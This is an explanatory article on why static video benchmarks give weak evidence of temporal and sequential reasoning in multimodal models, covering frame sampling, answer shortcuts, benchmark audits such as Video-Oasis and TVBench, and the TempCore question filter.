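# The limits of static benchmarks for measuring temporal and sequential reasoning in multimodal models

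## What makes a benchmark static, and what does it mean to reason over time?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or audio as well as text, and usually answers in text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, each with a right answer and a rule for scoring. Most video benchmarks are static, meaning that the questions and answers are fixed, the model answers each question in one step, and nothing it does changes what it sees next. Researchers disagree about how much evidence a good score on a static benchmark gives that a model can follow events as they unfold. They disagree partly because models don't take in video the way people do, and partly because different authors use words like "static" and "temporal" to mean different things.

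### How video reaches a model

Before a video reaches a model, software picks a limited number of still images, or frames, from it. This step is called frame sampling. A common rate is one frame per second (1 FPS), the default in Google's documentation for its Gemini models. Other systems take a fixed number of frames regardless of the video's length; *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) lists models that stop at 8, 20 or 32. Thirty-two frames sampled from a ten-minute video are about nineteen seconds apart.

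A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images or clips, then turns the frames into numerical features. A smaller network, the connector, converts those features into tokens, the units a language model reads. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video models, write the whole step as

z₁…z_L = P(E_v(x₁…x_T))

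where the x's are the T sampled frames, E_v is the encoder, P is the connector and the z's are the L tokens that come out. In Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the connector squeezes each 2 × 2 block of features into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The language model reads these tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

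L is limited because a model's context window (the amount it can read at once) is fixed and also has to hold the instructions, the question and the answer. Google's *Media resolution* page gives about 70 tokens per video frame as the default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, and 280 at high resolution. Ten minutes of video at 1 FPS is 600 frames, which take 42,000 tokens at the default setting and 168,000 at the high one. At 10 FPS, the default setting would take 420,000. Designers therefore have to choose between more frames and more detail in each frame, and whatever happens between two sampled frames is missing from the model's input.

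Each token also needs a marker of its position in time. The simplest scheme numbers the tokens consecutively, like words in a text. *VRoPE* (2025) describes this as the usual practice and criticises it for ignoring the frames' layout in space and time. Qwen3-VL gives each token position codes for time, height and width, and also writes the time as text (such as "3.0 seconds") before each group of frames. *TimeLens* (2025) tries two other methods, printing the time in red in the corner of the frame and listing all the sampling times once at the start of the prompt. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, identifies three ways a model can get information about order: the frames themselves, the written timestamps and the position codes. A correct answer about order does not show which of these the model used.

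### Questions, scores and the chance level

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a static benchmark as a set of inputs, a set of expected outputs and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. In a video benchmark, the input is usually a clip with a question and a few options, and the expected output is the letter of the right option. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

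Accuracy means little without the chance level, the average score from random guessing, which is 1/N for a question with N options. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) ask which of several cups hides a ball, so the chance level is one in three with three cups and one in two with two. Many benchmarks mix formats. If half the questions have two options and half have four, the chance level is 37.5%, and a reader who assumes 25% will overrate a model that scores 40%. Scores also vary by luck, and on 100 questions with three options, a pure guesser would typically score between about 24% and 43%.

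Scoring above 1/N also doesn't prove that a model used the video. When the wrong options are implausible, a model can pick the right one from the wording alone. This is an example of a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the ability the question is meant to test.

Guessing almost never produces the right answer to an open-ended question, but open-ended answers are harder to mark. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a benchmark of still-image puzzles. A program matches the multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank answers, and a second AI model judges the open-ended ones, so the judge's mistakes can affect the score.

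VisReason also comes with a human baseline, the score of people who take the same test. It is meant to put the models' scores in context and to confirm that the puzzles are solvable from the picture provided, since an item that people also fail may be broken. A human baseline depends heavily on the test conditions. Someone who replays a clip at full frame rate has more evidence than a model that receives 32 frames of it, so some of the gap between their scores may be due to the sampling.

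### Three meanings of "static"

A benchmark can be static in its input, its task or its question set. These are separate properties with different weaknesses, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

A static input, such as a photograph, does not change. A photograph can hold clues to the past (a puddle, a half-eaten meal), but questions about photographs cannot show whether a model can follow a change while it happens. Video can test this, but only if the question cannot be answered from a single frame.

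A static task ends after one answer. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an alternative. At round t, the model chooses its next action based on the history of observations and its own earlier actions, (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t). A one-answer test is the case where the history is a single observation. The paper argues that such a test gives a model little room to decide what evidence to look for and no chance to notice a mistake and recover. If only the final answer counts, a model that got there by a wrong route also scores the same as one that reasoned correctly. The paper proposes using interactive environments, in which the model acts and sees the result.

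A static question set never changes, which raises concerns about leakage. Chen and colleagues describe how researchers publish a benchmark online so that others can check it, and developers then sweep it up when they collect training data from the internet. The training data may contain the test questions verbatim or reworded. *MMBench-Live* (2026) notes that in multimodal tests, a leak through either the text or the images can inflate scores. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) adds that a model may become fitted to one task format without understanding much. *KBE-DME* (2025) adds that the difficulty of a fixed set stays the same while models improve, so the test eventually stops distinguishing between good models.

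Leakage can inflate a score, but it does not affect whether the questions require reasoning over time. A new question about the colour of a wall has not leaked, but it does not test temporal reasoning. The three properties can also occur in any combination. Liu and Lee's software can render any number of new cup-shuffling videos, so the input moves and the question set need not stay fixed, but each video still ends in one multiple-choice answer. Conversely, in a computer game with the same levels every time, the player acts throughout, but the levels can leak. Static video benchmarks, as defined at the start, have moving inputs, so criticism of them concerns the single answer, the fixed question set, and questions that make no use of the movement.

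Google has recently used "static" in another sense. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) applies the word to processing video at a fixed frame rate, in contrast to a newer mode in which the model chooses which parts to load and at what speed. This sense describes how the model takes in video, not how the test was designed. Still, the newer mode makes a static test slightly more interactive, because the model takes several steps on a question designed for one, and what it sees next depends on what it asked for. The events in the recording still do not react to anything the model does.

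### Order, memory and steps

Temporal reasoning means reaching an answer that depends on the order, duration, speed or change of events. In sequential reasoning, each step depends on the result of earlier steps. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Take a photograph of a door standing half open. Is someone opening it or closing it? Every position the door passes through on the way open, it can also pass through on the way shut, so the photograph fits both. More photographs do not help if they come in no particular order: run a clip of an opening door backwards and the result is a closing door made of exactly the same frames. Two frames in a known order are enough, provided they come from the same movement. If the gap is wider in the later one, the door is opening, and that is the whole inference. (A real frame may hold hints, such as a hand pushing at the edge. They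 make one answer likelier without settling it.)

In *Only Time Can Tell* (2019), Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues searched two large video collections for actions that need time to be recognised. They showed people clips with the frames shuffled and kept the actions that people could no longer recognise. They also kept actions that viewers often confused, such as opening and closing. Playing the trumpet, by contrast, is obvious from a single picture. *TraveLER* (2024) presents a system that examines videos frame by frame. One of its listed failures involves a woman at a window, because it is hard to tell from separate frames whether she is opening or closing it.

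A door that is open in the last frame may have been open all along, so it doesn't prove that anyone opened it. Under the labelling rule in *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an end state shows that an action took place only if an earlier frame shows the state before it. Establishing the order of two actions requires more evidence. In one example, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed in the early frames, and in the later frames the lamp is on and the notebook is open. The frames show that both actions took place but not which came first, so the correct answer is "unclear". The paper objects that most temporal benchmarks force a choice in such cases, which rewards lucky guesses.

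A task can also require several frames without requiring them in order, as Rahman points out. Shuffled frames still show how much road a car covered, but judging its speed also requires knowing how long that took.

In the cups example, someone hides a ball under the left of three identical cups, swaps left with middle, then swaps middle with right. The ball ends up on the right. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in the middle. Order matters here, as it does with the door, but the cups are harder because the viewer also has to track an intermediate state, the ball's current position. Each swap has to be applied to the state left by the previous one. Misreading one swap can make every later position wrong, and the last frame shows only three identical cups, with no evidence of how they were moved.

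Liu and Lee set two conditions on the task. The cups must look alike, because if one were red, a viewer could note which cup covered the ball and look for it at the end. The frames must also be close enough together for a viewer to be sure which cup is which from one frame to the next. To ensure this, they require 2d < Δ, where d is the farthest any cup moves between consecutive frames and Δ is the smallest distance between two cups.

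VisReason includes Sudokus, board-game positions and deduction puzzles. Solving a Sudoku from a photograph takes a sequence of steps but doesn't require tracking change over time. Filling in one cell rules out numbers in others, so later steps depend on earlier ones, often through a long chain. But the picture doesn't change, and the solver chooses the order of the steps, so two people can fill in the cells in different orders and reach the same grid. In the cups example, the events happen in a fixed order, which the viewer has to get from the video.

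| Task | Depends on order or change in the world? | Do later steps rest on earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the door? | No | No |
| Is the door opening or closing? | Yes | Hardly |
| Solve the Sudoku in the photograph | No | Yes |
| Which cup hides the ball after the swaps? | Yes | Yes |

A test can therefore be hard for different reasons. When a model picks the wrong cup, it may have failed to see the swaps, or it may have seen them and lost track, and the final answer alone does not show which happened.

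### What fixed tests do well

Static benchmarks became the standard because they are easy to run and repeat. A model attempts each question once, and a program can mark the answer. Liu and Lee chose multiple choice for this reason, even though their test is otherwise unusual. Most open benchmarks also publish their samples and answers, as *KBE-DME* notes, so that anyone can reproduce a comparison.

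Static benchmarks also make results comparable. Every model gets the same questions, even one released two years later, so researchers can compare two models item by item. That is harder in an interactive test, where two models may face different situations after their first move. Fixed questions also make controlled experiments easy. A researcher can rerun the same items with the video removed or the frames shuffled and see how the score changes. Much of the evidence against static benchmarks came from experiments like these.

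The drawback of this openness is that published questions can leak. Benchmark makers can keep the answers secret and mark submissions themselves, but Chen and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to check results independently and study errors in detail.

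## How do models score well on video tests without using time?

A model can answer a multiple-choice video question from the wording of the question and options, what it learned in training, or the content of the frames, without using the frames' order or timing. Researchers look for these shortcuts by removing information and checking whether the model still answers correctly. A blind test removes the video and leaves the question and options. A single-frame baseline replaces the video with one frame. Frame shuffling keeps the frames but puts them in random order.

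### Answers that need no pictures

In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) audited 14 video benchmarks and published examples of the shortcuts they found. One question gives the value of a share when its owner died ($150), the price at which her heir sold it ($180) and the capital gains tax rate (15%), and asks for the tax per share. A model with some knowledge of tax rules can calculate the answer, $4.50, without the video. Another question asks how many grandsons the founder of Gucci has, which a model may have learned from its training text.

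More often the model doesn't know the answer but can guess it, because the world is fairly predictable. One question asks where a screw packet went after someone tore it up. The options are a pocket, the floor under the sofa, the dustbin and a spot next to the toolbox, and people usually throw torn packets away. Another question asks what made a man in a red hat shrink. The right answer is a blue mushroom he ate, which anyone who knows the Super Mario games would guess. Researchers call an expectation like this a language prior when the model has learned it from text. Both questions are about events in their videos, and a model that guessed the dustbin would be wrong if the packet ended up in a pocket. But in most videos the likely thing happens, so such guesses are usually right.

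The options can also give the answer away. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) examined MVBench, a popular benchmark of 20 tasks meant to require temporal reasoning. One task offers the action in the video alongside its opposite, but some of the opposites are impossible, such as removing something *into* something. Other options read "not sure", which is never correct. In another task, the right option is sometimes the only one that mentions what the question asks about. In the counting task, the answer is "3" for 90 of the 200 questions, so answering "3" every time would score 45%. The best score Cores and colleagues got from a model with the full video was 46.5%. GPT-4o, without the video, answered "3" 88 times and scored 44%.

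Models can also answer some video questions from speech, without using the images. One question in Lim and colleagues' audit asks what a speaker thinks of a film version starring David Suchet. The speaker calls it a perfect example, so a transcript is enough to answer. Listening is a valid way to understand a video, but a question like this tests whether the model understands language. Written captions can also let a model answer without the images, but they are a less clear case. Captions in chronological order preserve the order of events, so a model that answers from them may have reasoned about time, just not from the images.

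### Answers that need pictures but not their order

Some questions in video benchmarks can be answered from almost any frame, such as "What is the weather like?" and "What colour are the wheels on the dog's skateboard?" Questions about actions can be just as easy to answer from a still, even when the task's name suggests otherwise. On MVBench's "fine-grained action" task, Cores and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 49% with one random frame, while Tarsier-34B, then one of the best video models, scored 48.5% with the whole clip.

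Other questions need several frames but not their order, such as one that asks what two judges have in common (both wear glasses). Lim and colleagues include in this group a question about how many times someone shows an object to the camera. A single-frame baseline would not reveal that these questions can be answered without frame order, so researchers also test models on shuffled frames.

### How the shortcuts get in

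Most of these faults come from the way people build benchmarks. Watching thousands of videos and writing careful questions about them is expensive, so builders work from something shorter. Lim and colleagues point to questions based on keyframes (a few representative stills) or transcripts. Questions written from stills can only cover what the stills show, not the movement between them, and questions written from transcripts are mostly about what people said.

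Language models also write many of the questions and answers in video tests. ChatGPT helped produce them for 11 of MVBench's 20 tasks. It worked from existing text annotations, and the wrong options it invented were often implausible. For a clip that moves from a prison to a bus, one wrong option was "From work to the gym". A model can reject that option from one frame of the prison, even though the question is about a sequence.

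Reusing old clips and annotations creates further problems. Clips from a television series come with character names that a model may have read about. Cores and colleagues found a question that anyone familiar with *House* could answer from the names in the options. Reused annotations also keep their original imbalances, such as the large number of threes.

### From single-frame bias to TVBench

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) tried to save on computing by training a model called Singularity on one randomly chosen frame from each video. It received 12 frames at test time, or 32 for the longest videos, but its training could not have taught it how one frame leads to the next. It still beat most models that had trained on many frames. On DiDeMo, where a model has to find the video that matches a description, Singularity ranked the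 right video first 53.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% for CLIP4Clip, which trained on 64 frames per video. On one of the question-answering sets, Singularity scored 43.5%, slightly below the best rival's 44.3%.

Lei and colleagues concluded that the popular datasets had a "static appearance bias", meaning they rewarded models for recognising objects and scenes. They proposed two replacement tasks using short clips of people handling things. In the stricter one, the description names the action but not the objects, as in "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", so recognising that the object is a bunch of keys does not help.

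Two years later, Cores and colleagues found the same problem in tests of large multimodal models. They identified three faults in popular tests: a single frame is often enough to answer a question, the text reveals too much about the answer, and many questions can be answered from world knowledge alone. They built TVBench to avoid all three. The table shows Tarsier-34B's accuracy on TVBench and two older benchmarks, MVBench and NExT-QA, as the model receives more of the video.

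| What the model receives | NExT-QA | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance level) | 20.0% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Question and options only | 47.6% | 35.7% | 34.4% |
| One random frame | 71.3% | 45.1% | 35.0% |
| Frames in random order | 78.5% | 61.2% | 38.0% |
| The video | 79.0% | 67.6% | 55.5% |

On NExT-QA, putting the frames in the right order raises the model's score by half a percentage point. On MVBench it adds about six points, but the model gets most of its margin over chance without it. On TVBench, the model scores close to chance with the first three kinds of input, and most of its gain comes from putting the frames in order.

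The remedy was mostly a matter of choosing better wrong answers. For the prison clip, TVBench offers "From prison to the bus" and "From the bus to prison". Both places appear in the video, so recognising them no longer settles anything. Cores and colleagues wrote the questions from fixed templates, reused the same options across a task where they could, and balanced how often each option is correct. They dropped the questions about television plots. (The makers of *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* took another route and used pairs of closely matched videos.)

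Removing the answer options didn't fix the problem. Across three open-ended benchmarks, shuffling the frames lowered Tarsier-34B's score by less than three points on average. Some questions were still easy to guess, such as which wrist a person wears a watch on. Open-ended answers also need a judge, and the scores varied with the model used as the judge. Llama 3, answering one of the benchmarks without any video, scored 29.1% when GPT-3.5 graded the answers and 51.9% when another copy of Llama 3 did. In one case, Llama 3 answered a question with a general list of desert plants without seeing the video, and GPT-3.5 gave it the highest possible mark.

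TVBench has become a little easier to answer without frame order since then. In 2024 no model got above 34.7% on it from text alone. Lim and colleagues later ran newer models on most of its questions and got up to 40.9% from text, 43.4% from the middle frame and 45.9% from shuffled frames. A blind test only shows that the models tested could not find a shortcut, and a better model may find one. But scores with the full video have risen much further. In a November 2026 update, Cores and colleagues report 87.35% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The controls in the table above come from a 2024 model, but 87% is so far above any TVBench score reached without frame order that the best current models are very probably using it.

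### Do models take the shortcut when they can watch?

A high score without the video proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a model used it when the video was available. Cores and colleagues found that Tarsier-34B's correct answers on MVBench with and without the video agreed 85.3% of the time, and they took this as a sign of strong reliance on the text. But a person who knows how to cook could also answer many questions about a cooking video without seeing it, and might still watch it if it were available.

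To show whether a model is using a shortcut or the video, a test has to make the two lead to different answers. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) did this with cooking videos in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They cut each video into steps and rearranged them, so that someone might serve the dish before cooking it, then asked which step came first, which came last and what the order was. People got 94.9% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open-weight model, got only 16%. The researchers also asked the questions with black screens and unrelated videos, where the correct response was that the action wasn't there. Across all three conditions, between 56% and 70% of each model's errors were the answer that sounded most plausible as text.

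Sethuraman and colleagues also looked inside a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They replaced the real video with a black one and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The value was 4.27 for neutral questions but fell to 0.48 when the question listed the steps in their usual order, which means the model responded in nearly the same way with or without the real video. This is good evidence that some models do take the shortcut, at least when the prompt makes it very easy, although the gap between Gemini and Qwen shows how much models vary.

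*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) replaces text answer options with strips of video frames. Each question is about what happens before or after an action, such as a person sitting down, and has four options: the correct strip, the same frames in reverse order, a scramble of frames from across the video, and frames from the wrong side of the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 40 points lower with these options than with text options, and more than half of the models scored below chance.

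That drop isn't a clean measure of how much the text had been giving away, because the two versions differ in more than their medium. With strips instead of named actions, a model also has to tell a clip from its own reversal and keep track of many more images. The scores below chance suggest that the models favoured one of the wrong strips, since blind guessing would have put them at about 25%. Chakraborty and colleagues say they do not tackle language shortcuts directly, but they do show that a model can name the next event correctly and still fail to recognise it in pictures.

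### The Video-Oasis audit

Lim and colleagues' audit is the broadest attempt so far to count shortcuts. It covers 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks, including MVBench, TVBench and Video-MME, a widely used general test. They ran six tests, each with three models, and the table gives the range of the three scores for each test.

| Test | What the models receive besides the question and options | Accuracy |
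|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | 33.5–36.2% |
| Audio | A transcript of the speech | 45.9–47.6% |
| Narrative | Eight captions in chronological order | 42.6–45.0% |
| Centre frame | The middle frame | 40.2–43.0% |
| Frame shuffling | Up to 128 frames in random order | 50.7–52.4% |
| Bag of frames | 32 frames, which the model compares with the options one at a time | 31.4–32.8% |

The chance level is 25.6%, or 24.9% for the audio test, which excludes several benchmarks that have no usable speech. The bag-of-frames test uses a simpler kind of model, which measures how well a single image matches a piece of text. This model picks the option that best matches the frames overall and cannot represent their order.

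Lim and colleagues count a question as having a shortcut if all three models answer it correctly in at least one of the six tests. This rule removes 13,084 questions, or 54% (55% in the abstract of a later version), and leaves 11,332. The models could answer the removed questions either without seeing the pictures or without knowing their order. The figure is sometimes misread as showing that models can answer half of all video questions without looking, but three of the six tests do show the model pictures.

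The rule removed about 76% of the questions in both Video-MME and EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, but only 32% of those in MINERVA, a test of complex reasoning. On EgoSchema, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.9% from eight captions and 62.4% from the video. On Video-MME, it scored 65.3% from the frames and 64.0% from transcripts alone, for the videos that had them.

People also checked some of the results and restored 804 questions, about 3% of the whole collection, that the shuffling test had wrongly removed. Models can sometimes answer a question that depends on the order of events even when the frames are shuffled, either by luck or by working out the order from the content. For example, most people shown a full glass and an empty one would put the full one first.

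### How much of the 54% is luck?

With 18 attempts at each question, some right answers will be accidents. Lim and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which marks a question as solvable if any one model gets it right in any test. It marks 92.7% of the questions. That sounds damning until one works out what guessing would do. If every question had four options and every model guessed at random, the share with at least one correct answer would be

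1 − (3/4)¹⁸ ≈ 99%.

So the looser rule tells us almost nothing about shortcuts. The strict rule holds up far better. Three random guessers are all right on a given question one time in 64, and over six tests the share they would mark is

1 − (1 − 1/64)⁶ ≈ 9%.

If 9% of the questions without a shortcut were marked by chance as having one, the true share with a shortcut would be about 49%, since 49% plus 9% of the other 51% is roughly 54%.

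Real guesses aren't independent, though. The models learned from similar data, some are closely related, and the same model is often used in several of the tests. Two models with the same prior about torn packets will guess the same bin. The looser rule's result suggests this, because 92.7% is below what independent guessers would reach, although questions with more than four options and benchmarks without an audio test also lower it. Shared guesses make the strict rule less accurate. Suppose all the models made the same guess on a given question in every test. The rule would then mark 25% of the questions that have no shortcut, and the true share with one would drop to about 38%.

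The number of options also matters. On a question with two options, three random guessers will all answer correctly one time in eight, so over six tests they would mark 55% of such questions for removal. Three of TVBench's ten tasks have two options. The audit removed 45% of TVBench, a surprisingly large share for a benchmark built to resist shortcuts, but luck must account for a fair part of it.

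A rougher estimate avoids the three-model rule. If a model with accuracy a answers some questions correctly from its input and guesses on the rest with chance accuracy c, the first group makes up (a − c) / (1 − c) of the questions. For the shuffled frames, this gives 34% to 36%, depending on the model. About a third of the questions seem to have a shortcut from shuffled frames alone, not counting those whose only shortcut is a transcript or caption. The three-model rule also errs in the other direction, because it keeps a question when only two of the three models can answer it by a shortcut.

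Lim and colleagues replaced many of the models to check whether the result depended on which ones they had chosen, using text-only models for the three tests without pictures. The new models marked 12,150 questions, which overlapped 90% with the original set. That much agreement would not arise from independent luck, but it could come from tendencies the models share. The exact figure of 54% is somewhat doubtful, but the finding that shortcuts are very common does not depend on it.

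### What the filter leaves behind

On the remaining 11,332 questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.2%, down from 51.2% on the full collection. GPT-4o scored 27.5%, and VideoAuto-R1, the best of the ordinary open models, scored 36.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 46.7%. Lim and colleagues conclude that most current models perform close to chance once the shortcuts are removed.

Some of that drop would have happened even if the remaining questions could be answered without using time. The filter removes questions that models answered correctly, so a larger share of the remaining questions are ones that models get wrong. If three models knew nothing about a set of four-option questions and all made the same guess on each, the filter would remove the quarter they happened to get right, and they would score zero on the rest, which is worse than chance. Real cases are less extreme, but the filter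 still lowers scores in this way. The effect should be strongest for the models that did the filtering. But Eagle2.5, which took part in every filtering test but one, scored 34.5%, while InternVL-3 and GPT-4o, which took no part, scored 31.6% and 27.5%. These scores are evidence against a large penalty for the filtering models, but not against a smaller one that all models share because they make similar mistakes.

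Lim and colleagues anticipated this objection and offered some evidence against it. They compared the 6,609 questions that their three strongest models all got wrong with the 11,332 that survived the filter. The overlap was 44.6%, which they take to mean that the filter does more than pick out hard questions. But the two sets differ in size. If the percentage refers to the larger set, it could not have exceeded 58% even if every hard question had survived, and 44.6% is fairly close to that. Their comparison between benchmarks is more convincing. Qwen2.5-VL originally did better on MVBench than on EgoSchema (71.2% against 62.4%), yet the filter removed more of EgoSchema and cut the model's score there by 40.5 points, compared with 20.7 on MVBench. A filter that only removed easy questions would probably have affected MVBench more.

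They also tested Eagle2.5 on 2,945 questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the video. Showing the model that part raised its score from 35.0% to 50.8% on the surviving questions and from 78.0% to 80.8% on the ones with shortcuts. The second group had less room to improve, but the model's errors still fell proportionally more on the surviving questions (24% against 13%). So the surviving questions do depend more on finding the right moment. The experiment didn't test whether they also depend on the *order* of moments.

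The near-chance scores are also out of date for at least one part of the collection. TVBench supplied 1,206 of the surviving questions, and Qwen2.5-VL got 38.3% of them right. In Cores and colleagues' November 2026 update, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 88.6% of TVBench's 2,525 questions correctly and missed about 287. Even if all of those errors fell among the 1,206 surviving questions, the model would have got 76% of them right, provided the two versions of the question set match.

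## How can a designer check whether a single question needs time?

Designers can easily misjudge what a model needs to answer a question about the order of events. For *DementiaCare-Bench*, Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI models write 2,023 multiple-choice questions about training videos for dementia caregivers. They meant 77.7% of the questions to require the frames in order, but when they measured what each question needed, 34.8% did. GPT-4o could answer about half of the questions from the text alone. The models that wrote the questions had worked from written records of the clips, and a question based on a written account of a sequence can often be answered from text.

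An audit like Video-Oasis estimates how common shortcuts are across thousands of questions, where lucky guesses partly average out. A designer checking one question needs repeated runs, several models, or both, because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess.

### The least information that is enough

Sheikholeslami and colleagues gave each question to GPT-4o with no frames, with one frame, with all the sampled frames shuffled, and with the same frames in order. A question counts as temporal only if the model needs the ordered frames to answer it. If the model also succeeds with shuffled frames, the question needs frames but not their order.

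Each condition ran five times with the answer options rearranged, and the model had to be right every time. Rearranging the options matters because a model's answer can depend on their order. In *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 video benchmarks, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried eight option orders with Qwen3-VL-8B, and its answer changed on 37% of the questions in the median benchmark. Requiring five correct runs also makes a lucky pass unlikely, since random guessing would get a four-option question right all five times only about one time in a thousand.

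The strict rule can mislabel questions because a model that is usually right still counts as failing. Suppose a model can't answer a question from text or one frame, but gets it right 80% of the time from several frames, whatever their order. It has a 33% chance of being right in all five runs with ordered frames and a 67% chance of being wrong at least once in five runs with shuffled frames. The rule would label about 22% of such questions temporal, even though frame order makes no difference to them.

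### TempCore: does it matter which frames the model sees?

TempCore picks out time-dependent questions from existing benchmarks without any shuffling. It compares a model's answers when given the most relevant parts of a video with its answers when given the least relevant parts.

First, SigLIP2, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, scores the frames for relevance to the question and the answer text. A video model then answers the question from the 32 most relevant frames, and again from the 32 least relevant. Eight open models do this, ranging from 256 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. The frame selection sensitivity (FSS) of a question is

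FSS = (R_best − R_worst) / 8

where R_best and R_worst are the numbers of models that answer correctly from each set of frames. A question counts as sensitive if its FSS is above 0.15 or below −0.15.

If six of eight models answer correctly with the best frames and four with the worst, the FSS is 2/8 = 0.25, and the question counts as sensitive. If five are correct with the best frames and four with the worst, the FSS is 1/8 = 0.125, and the question doesn't count. With eight models, the threshold of 0.15 therefore requires a net change of at least two models.

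A question can be sensitive to the choice of frames and still be easy to guess, so TempCore also uses a language independence score (LIS). The eight models answer without any usable picture, and

LIS = 1 − R_none / 8

where R_none is the number that are right. A question with an LIS of 0.5 or less counts as solvable from text. If three models can guess the answer to the question in the example above, its LIS is 0.625 and it stays in. If four can, it drops out.

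The table shows the results for six benchmarks. The last column counts questions that are sensitive in either direction and not solvable from text.

| Benchmark | More models right with relevant frames | Fewer models right with relevant frames | Solvable from text | Sensitive and not solvable from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 5.6% | 1.9% | 33.4% | 5.5% |
| NExT-QA | 7.7% | 2.3% | 37.0% | 7.3% |
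| EgoSchema | 18.8% | 3.2% | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 21.3% | 6.4% | 36.6% | 19.5% |
| Video-MME | 29.7% | 6.4% | 31.3% | 25.6% |
| MLVU | 36.0% | 8.2% | 35.6% | 31.0% |

A plausible explanation for some negative scores is that the frames most relevant to a question can be the wrong ones for answering it. For the question "Did the yellow object leave the scene?", SigLIP2 picks frames that show the object, which are the wrong ones for seeing it leave. TempCore therefore counts negative scores as sensitive too. Some negative scores must also be luck, and luck should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. The number of negative scores is therefore a rough ceiling on the number of positive scores that are accidents. That ceiling is about a third of positive scores on MVBench and under a quarter on MLVU.

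The developers also compared the scores with the judgement of an annotator, who rated 100 questions from 1 to 5 for how much they needed temporal information. Questions where relevant frames helped averaged 4.66, those where they hurt averaged 3.55, and insensitive ones averaged 2.98. The ratings had a moderate rank correlation of 0.39 with the size of the FSS. The annotator gave a 4 or 5 to 83% of the questions that TempCore classified as sensitive, but also to 48% of those it classified as insensitive. Since insensitive questions are the majority in every benchmark, TempCore may be missing many questions that need temporal information. The comparison also relies on only one person, who skipped questions where the answer seemed unclear.

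### Which frames, or in what order?

Suppose a shop sign is visible for two seconds of a ten-minute video, and the question is what the sign says. The most relevant frames include the sign and the least relevant don't, so the FSS could be as high as 1, even though a single photograph of the sign would answer the question. TempCore does not claim to measure temporal reasoning. It describes sensitivity to the choice of frames as necessary for temporal reasoning but not sufficient.

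Even "necessary" seems too strong for the score as they compute it. In a five-second clip of a door, almost any 32 frames, viewed in order, will show whether it is opening or closing. The question depends entirely on order, but its FSS could easily be zero. In a clip with fewer than 64 scored frames, the best 32 and the worst 32 overlap. On MVBench, the average size of the FSS is 4.5% where 32 frames make up at least half of the scored frames, and 9.5% where they make up less than a tenth. So some of the difference between MVBench and MLVU in the table comes from the length of their videos. The developers acknowledge that questions about causal order, duration or changes of state may not show up in the score.

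Testing for order requires changing the order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) defines order sensitivity for a set of n questions as

Δ = (1/n) Σ (c_ordered − c_shuffled)

where each c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paper estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole videos rather than questions, since questions about the same video tend to succeed or fail together. For one question and one model, the difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a designer would have to average it over several models and several random orders.

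Shuffling the frames usually lowers accuracy only slightly on existing benchmarks. Song and colleagues tested this on 51 benchmarks, and on the median benchmark, a model given shuffled frames kept 96% of its accuracy with the full video. It kept more than 90% on six of the 15 benchmarks whose makers claim they test temporal reasoning.

### How far do the labels depend on the models?

An FSS of zero can mean that all eight models were right with both sets of frames, or that all eight were wrong with both. A question that is too hard for small models therefore gets the same score as one that can be answered from any frame. Some of the eight models also add very little to the score. VideoLLaMA3-2B's accuracy differed by at most one point between the best and worst frames on each of the six benchmarks, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B's differed by 21 points on MLVU.

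Lucky guesses can inflate the language score. If eight models guess independently on a four-option question, at least four of them will be right 11% of the time. On a two-option question, this happens 64% of the time, so most two-option questions would count as solvable from text even if the text gave no clues. TempCore also checked whether training on video had made the models better at guessing, by adding three models trained only on text. Average accuracy without frames changed by less than three points on every benchmark, which suggests that video training made little difference, but the check doesn't show how well a much larger model could guess.

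DementiaCare-Bench shows more clearly how much the choice of model matters, because researchers later tested other models on it. On a held-out part of the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 55.3% of the "temporal" questions correctly without any frames, though some of those will be lucky guesses. The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly five times out of five from the ordered frames, yet in the main evaluation GPT-4o got only 61.8% of the temporal ones right with frames. Something in the evaluation, perhaps the number of frames or the prompt, differed from the labelling enough to change a large share of the answers.

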